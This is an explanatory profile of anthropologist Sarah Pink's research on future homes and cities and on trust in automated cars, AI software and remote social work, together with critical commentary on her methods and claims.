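An aged-care provider would also want to know whether the devices keep people out of residential care for longer. To find out, it would have to follow a larger group, preferably alongside similar people without the devices.

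### The Laureate Fellowship and the FUTURES Hub

In 2023 the ARC awarded Pink one of 17 Australian Laureate Fellowships. Hers is worth A$3,074,590 and runs from June 2024 to 2029. She became a fellow of the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia in 2019, and has two honorary doctorates, including one awarded by Malmö University in Sweden in 2023. She is a visiting professor at Halmstad and at the University of the West of England, according to *FUTURES Thoughts*, Malmö University's announcement of a talk she gave in April 2026.

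The fellowship project concerns Australia's plans to become one of the world's top ten digital economies by 2030 and to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050. Pink set up the FUTURES Hub at Monash to study how people will live with these changes and improvise to reshape them. Monash University's *FUTURES Hub* page lists a team of Pink, the research fellows Melisa Duque and Robert Lundberg, and two doctoral students. They study homes, workplaces and cities, mainly in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia.

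According to the Australian Research Council's *2023 Laureate Profile*, the project is meant to produce "large-scale qualitative models" of possible Australian futures and combine them with quantitative forecasts. Digital Energy Futures had a similar aim and got as far as producing scenarios that others could model. The hub's task is harder in one respect, because its subject is much wider than electricity. Forecasters can convert a new habit into kilowatt-hours, but they have no comparable unit for how a neighbourhood or a workplace will feel.

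Like the energy project, the work on homes began with a review of what organisations already expect. In the *Home Futures report*, Duque and Pink compared visions of Australian home life from industry, government, universities and think tanks, and looked for gaps in what these could show about how people might live. The team's own fieldwork is meant to fill those gaps.

### A tour of a home in 2050

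For this fieldwork Pink has adapted the video tour and the video re-enactment, the two methods she developed to study housework. She calls the new versions the pre-tour and the pre-enactment, and described them in the interview with Snell.

The researchers first describe a few conditions for 2050, such as how many days are projected to be above 40°C or what the air quality could be like. In the pre-tour, the participant leads them through the home as it might be under those conditions. In the pre-enactment, the participant performs a routine they might have by then. Someone doing the laundry, for example, might hang it indoors beside a window hot enough to dry it. Others might open and close windows at different times, move activities to other rooms, use an underground garage as a cool room or cover the garden. Pink mentioned these as possibilities the method opens up, but didn't say how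 many participants had chosen each one. The researchers also ask what people would want life in the home to feel like.

People may be the best authority on how they usually clean their own bathroom, but nobody has that authority about life in 2050. Participants also have to imagine the heat while standing in a room at today's temperature, so they lack some of the bodily knowledge that made the older method useful. Many will have moved or died by 2050, leaving the house to someone with other habits.

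Still, the house itself is real, so a participant can see which window gets the afternoon sun and whether a drying rack would fit beside it, and may discover that the coolest room is the one where they keep the boxes. A questionnaire about climate change would be unlikely to uncover this. But the result depends heavily on the conditions the researchers choose. If they ask only about heat, they will hear about shade and cool rooms, and little about floods or the rent. Repeating the tour with different conditions would show which of a participant's choices stay the same.

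Lundberg and Pink have since taken the method outdoors with the "urban pre-tour", which they introduced in *Preempting experiential city futures* (2026), published online in *Ethnography* in August. It builds on earlier methods in which researchers film while they accompany people through a city, such as Pink's walks around the community garden. They argue that anyone planning a future city should consider how residents experience its weather, buildings, technologies and other species, and what futures they imagine from that experience. The method may work better on the street than in the house, because residents have less to imagine. On a hot afternoon they can already feel where there is no shade, and a council deciding where to plant trees could use their answers now.

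## What does she argue about trust in technology and AI?

Trust is one of the feelings Pink has in mind when she asks people how they would want life in 2050 to feel. She thinks trust comes from a person's whole situation, so nobody can design it into a product. Companies and governments usually ask how to get people to trust a technology, which she considers the wrong question.

### Trust that matches the machine

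Pink opposes a view of trust that is common in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. This view treats trust as a user's attitude to a system, and holds that it should match the system's reliability. Drivers trust a partly automated car too much if they read messages while it steers and it sometimes loses the lane, and too little if they keep grabbing the wheel from a car that steers better than they do. On this view, engineers can test how reliable the system is, and their job is to make it reliable and to show users when it isn't.

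*Multidisciplinary perspectives on Human-AI team trust*, a recent statement of this approach, asks when people choose to rely on artificial teammates and how designers can make those teammates trustworthy. In *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2026) criticise software researchers for seldom defining trust or using established models of it. A programmer may accept an assistant's code without trusting it, or may trust code that has security flaws. Baltes and colleagues therefore do not assume that more trust is better, and want researchers to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate trust.

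This approach gives engineers something to measure. It also lets an outsider tell a user that their confidence is misplaced.

### A feeling about what happens next

Pink (2022), in *Trust, Ethics and Automation*, defines trust as a feeling about what is going to happen next, "between what we know and what we think we know". It usually comes from familiarity. A commuter getting into the car on an ordinary morning trusts the brakes without deciding to. The feeling also depends on the road, the person's memories, and their confidence that the people behind the system are acting ethically. If any of these changes, trust may change too, even though the technology is the same.

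Pink developed the idea through her research on self-driving cars. In *Will my self driving car kill me?*, a 2018 Monash University keynote, she complained that the industry's optimistic stories work only if people "accept, trust and adapt as required". In *Trust in self driving cars*, from the same year, Pink, Raats and colleagues proposed going beyond psychological theories of trust.

Pink and four colleagues published a fuller version in *Design Studies* in 2020. *Design anthropology for emerging technologies* is about trust and sharing in self-driving cars, and came out of the Vinnova-funded Volvo project, which included everyday fieldwork and Wizard of Oz tests. Lindgren, Fors and colleagues (2020) wrote separately about the five families who lived with partly automated cars, in *Anticipatory experience in everyday autonomous driving*.

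Pink's 2022 chapter summarises the two articles' findings on trust. Participants placed trust in memories and objects as well as in the car. Their trust in the automated features differed from person to person, and rose and fell with the stretch of road during a single journey. She concludes that they were sensing whether they would be safe rather than rationally judging the ethics designed into the vehicle.

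Engineers could accept much of this. Automated steering works better on some roads than on others, so a driver whose trust falls on a winding road may be correctly matching it to the car's reliability. The memories and objects are harder to fit into the engineers' theory. Researchers could find out which account explains more by comparing each driver's trust on each stretch of road with how well the car performed there.

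The team also made design cards about trust and sharing for workshops with industry. According to Halmstad University's *Future Urban Mobilities*, the cards were partly meant to correct how HCI researchers use such words.

### Who should die in a crash?

Pink mainly criticizes a chain of reasoning she finds in company and government publications. According to this reasoning, if engineers give a machine human ethics, people will trust it and use it, and society will get safer roads and lower emissions. Her example of the first step is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which MIT researchers asked people whom a self-driving car should hit if it could not avoid everyone. They collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

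Pink calls this approach "extractivist" because it takes people's ethical judgements out of the situations in which they make them and puts them into a machine. Most people will never face such a choice, and she doubts that they will decide whether to get into the car on that basis. A parent may care more about whether the car will wait while a child looks for a missing shoe.

Her other main example is a 2019 World Economic Forum proposal for software that decides when to charge an electric car. It would learn how much the owner cares about cost, convenience and range. Pink objects that people also act out of care for others and that their circumstances change. Someone might keep the battery full in case an elderly parent has a fall. But an engineer could make the software account for that, so the example shows that the proposal was too narrow rather than that the approach can't work.

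She also criticises the methods used to study trust. With Kaspar Raats and others, she reviewed 258 human-computer interaction articles on trust in automation from 1991 to 2019, and found that most relied on laboratory experiments and questionnaires. In a 2020 survey by the American Automobile Association, 12% of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car and 28% didn't know how they felt. Pink thinks surveys rarely reveal how people truly feel.

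Her criticism works well against companies that treat trust as something to win from customers. It is less effective against Baltes and colleagues, who want programmers to trust an assistant only as much as the quality of its code justifies.

### Nine people who work with AI software

*Trust, Artificial Intelligence and Software Practitioners* draws on interviews with nine people who made, sold or used AI-based software. The interviews took place by video call during Australia's lockdowns and lasted about an hour each. Pink wrote the paper with Emma Quilty, an anthropologist who worked with her at Monash, and two software engineering researchers at the university.

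The interviewees talked about their own lives and jobs, and did not mention academic theories of trust or industry schemes for trustworthy AI. One developer compared trusting software to trusting the person who cooks your meal in a restaurant. Henry, a team leader, said people could lose trust in his software when someone combined it with something he hadn't considered, even though he had not changed any code. Catherine, an engineer at a water treatment plant, spent about two years persuading its board to automate. The board agreed after assurances about cybersecurity, and because the system would save it from building a new part of the plant.

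These stories fit Pink's view that trust depends on circumstances. But the interviewees also saw trustworthiness as a quality of the software, and some wanted to measure it. One suggested that the government set the measures and give tax relief for products that met them. Pink and her colleagues themselves write that trust, like security, is very hard to add later if developers haven't designed it in. This is difficult to reconcile with their claim in the same article that no AI system can be inherently trustworthy.

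The strongest support for the engineers' view comes from Jason, who managed a team in an underground coal mine. Older miners often overrode the automation and drove the machine themselves. By his account, they were right about 90% of the time, but the rest of the time they caused delays or broke something. The computer, he said, did better every day. So the miners trusted the machine less than its performance justified. Jason thought this was partly because the results were stored in the computer, where the miners couldn't see them, and showing them the results might have helped. The researchers gave more weight to whether the miners had become open to trusting the machine at all.

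The researchers did not interview the miners, who may have known of conditions in which the machine failed. Jason himself watched it for glitches and felt he had to babysit it.

*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of African ideas of trust, cites the interviews as evidence that professionals draw on their experience and relationships at work to define trustworthy software. Nine interviews can show that these definitions vary, but not how common each one is.

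### Social workers who could not visit

Pink's clearest example of people losing and rebuilding trust concerns trust in their own judgement. During the pandemic she studied child protection in four English local authorities with Harry Ferguson, a professor of social work, and Laura Kelly. They report in *12 lessons for children's social work from practising under Covid in England* that from April 2020 they interviewed 48 social workers, family support workers and managers, many of them monthly, and spoke to 22 family members.

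Before the pandemic, social workers relied on home visits to judge whether a child was safe. In *Digital social work*, Pink, Ferguson and Kelly (2020) describe how social workers on video calls could not smell mould, cannabis or air freshener used to hide another smell. They also could not sense that there had just been an argument, or know whether someone was hiding in a cupboard. "We will only see what we're shown," one said. Pink later told Bautista Santiago and Contreras Román that there was a "vacuum of trust".

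The social workers filled it by improvising. One, whose work phone had broken, used her own with the number withheld to video-call an 11-year-old she was worried about. He didn't want to answer her questions, so she talked about other things and slipped the questions in while watching his face. She decided that no urgent visit was needed. Other children carried the phone around the house, and a child who fetched a yogurt might show the social worker what was in the fridge. Pink had asked adults to do much the same in her video tours.

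Some social workers preferred a video call for a difficult conversation because they had to wear a mask on visits. One supported two parents through a crisis with about four calls in a day. The social workers gradually combined calls with visits, though they still thought a call could never replace being there.

The study explains well how social workers regained their confidence, but it doesn't show whether that confidence was justified. One said of a mother on a video call, "I could tell what she was saying was honest." The social worker may have been right, but the interviews can't confirm it, and a mistake could leave a child in danger.

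Later research gives some reason for concern. *Digital social work post-Covid has ongoing risks*, from the British Association of Social Workers, describes a University of Manchester review of studies from 2000 to 2022. Some social workers could not tell during a call whether an adult who posed a risk was present. The review also discusses Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, a child murdered during the pandemic. A social work visit to him had an unclear purpose, partly because practitioners and managers had relied on remote communication just before it.

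That failure was between colleagues, so it isn't direct evidence against video calls with families, and short, frequent contact also had benefits, according to the review. But to know how far to rely on the calls, a local authority would have to compare social workers' conclusions from them with the findings of later visits.

### From trustworthy technology to trusted futures

Pink and Quilty turn these ideas into a short book, *Can We Trust Technology?* (2025). They start from falling trust in organisations and new technologies, and from the millions that governments, companies and research funders are spending on technologies people will trust. They doubt that tech workers can produce such technologies, or that users will ever truly trust them. The book draws on ethnographic research with people who develop and use technologies, and covers theories of trust, then the organisations with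 a stake in it, and then everyday life.

Pink and Quilty propose aiming for "trusted futures" instead. In *Meet the Author*, Pink describes these as futures in which people feel confident, safe, included and in control in their everyday surroundings. The car industry asks how to make people trust self-driving cars so that society can have safer roads. Pink would first ask what would make life feel trusted, and then which technologies could be part of it. For someone who can't drive, the answer might be a more frequent bus. She says it would be naive to use the idea of trusted futures as a template for designing the future.

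One of Pink's earlier projects suggests how this could work. Melbourne's city council wanted to install sensors in public places ethically, so her team asked people in a park to complete the phrase "If I was a sensor". They said whom they would share their data with and how they would look after the public or the environment. Pink told Bautista Santiago and Contreras Román that people find it very hard to imagine themselves in the future, but reveal a lot about their values when they play a role. An engineer could build a sensor that shares data only with the people participants named.

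No reviews of the book seem to have appeared yet. One objection is that a person can feel safe in a dangerous system. On Volvo's test track, a hidden human drove the "self-driving" car that passengers came to trust, so their feeling, though genuine, was not evidence that a computer could drive. Pink does ask for more than pleasant feelings. In the 2022 chapter, she says she wants automated systems to belong to just surroundings where human rights are respected, but someone still has to check the brakes and the accident records.

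Feeling trust may also make people less watchful. A resident who mistrusts the sensor in the park may be the first to ask where its data goes. Benjamin (2023), in *Mistrust Issues*, argues that governments and companies use talk of trust to gain legitimacy and leave people no room to mistrust. Pink shares this dislike of trust as a commodity, yet she has invited listeners to imagine futures in which "we trust absolutely in the circumstances in which we find ourselves".

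Her account also gives engineers no way to know when they have succeeded. They can count how often a car brakes late, but they have no comparable test for whether people feel trust in a future, and they don't control many of the circumstances that affect that feeling. Her account is more useful for understanding why people accept or refuse a system than for deciding whether they should accept it.

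### Why she distrusts foresight

In August 2025 Pink published "Futures Anthropology for the Polycrisis" in the journal *Anthropological Forum*. A polycrisis is a set of crises, such as climate change and wars, that happen together and make each other harder to deal with. Organisations such as the World Economic Forum often respond with foresight, a set of organised methods for preparing for possible futures.

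Pink explains her objection in *Futures anthropology, foresight and the polycrisis*, a 2025 podcast from the Centre for Sociodigital Futures. An organisation that has defined a problem looks for knowledge that fits it. It usually holds workshops, often with experts and leaders who already have influence, and uses surveys that other people designed for other purposes. It gets an answer to its question but is unlikely to learn that it asked the wrong one. The energy industry's scenarios, for example, have no data on everyday life.

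Pink also draws on the anthropologist Janet Roitman to reject the idea that a crisis peaks and then ends once someone solves it. She thinks people always live with uncertainty and improvise their way through it. Her workshops with Akama make use of this uncertainty, while foresight is meant to reduce it.

She adds that people were already recommending foresight for the sustainability crisis in the 1990s, and that the crisis has since got worse. This argument is weaker than her point about the wrong question, because governments can ignore a good warning. But her point about the wrong question applies to anthropologists too. Pink acknowledges that universities and funded projects also limit what researchers can find out. Her own energy team used workshops and put "foresights" in a report's title, though it did its fieldwork first.

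Other anthropologists see more value in foresight. *Futures thinking as collaborative practice in anthropology* (2025) recommends combining scenarios with a version of the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions in several rounds and respond to each other's views. It says anthropologists distrust such methods because corporations have taken them over, but that the methods' purpose suits anthropology. If so, who takes part may matter more than which method they use.

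Pink accepts that some foresight is participatory and well meant. But according to Malmö University, she argued in her April 2026 talk in Malmö, subtitled "let's burst the foresight bubble together", that neither participatory foresight nor academic theory is enough on its own. She wants researchers to work with people in other sectors and combine their expertise, which she calls engaged scholarship.

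In the podcast she mentions working with Australian experts who plan large transitions, such as the shift to net zero emissions. She "complicates" their plans with evidence about how people live, rather than telling them the plans are wrong. This work is useful, but it is closer to good participatory foresight than the title of her talk suggests.

### Halford's question about power

Susan Halford, who co-directs the Centre for Sociodigital Futures and hosted the podcast, agreed with much of this but asked how research on everyday life can help when some organisations have far more power than others to decide the future.

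Pink replied that she doesn't claim to influence industry or governments directly. She looks for partners who can take the knowledge into places she can't reach. In Sweden and Brazil she has worked with user experience researchers inside large technology companies, who already know what their employers don't understand about people and how to get those employers to listen. She added that companies and governments work in short cycles, so researchers have to fit their findings into those cycles.

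This is realistic, and she learned it partly at Volvo. But a user experience team can usually change a product more easily than it can stop one. Pink told Bautista Santiago and Contreras Román that her partners already want to design well, which leaves out any company that doesn't. In the same interview, she said she did not know how small projects could expand into a national or global vision, or whether that vision should respect the wishes of people who prefer petrol cars.

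### What she has said about AI

Pink has mostly discussed AI as something people will have to live with. In a 2017 piece with Burgos, she said that AI seemed inevitable because it was already becoming part of everyday life, and that some of what it could do was appealing. She wanted to know how people could live with it comfortably. She was more worried about predictive analytics, which she called "terrifying" for an anthropologist.

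In the 2022 chapter, she criticised an IBM article on trust in AI because it drew on 30 AI scientists and "leading thinkers", but not on the people who would have to live with the technology. She also objected to its suggestion that companies should educate the public about AI's opportunities. In the 2025 podcast, she listed "runaway technology that is not being regulated" among the world's crises, but did not say what rules she wanted. She does not appear to have published anything on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI.
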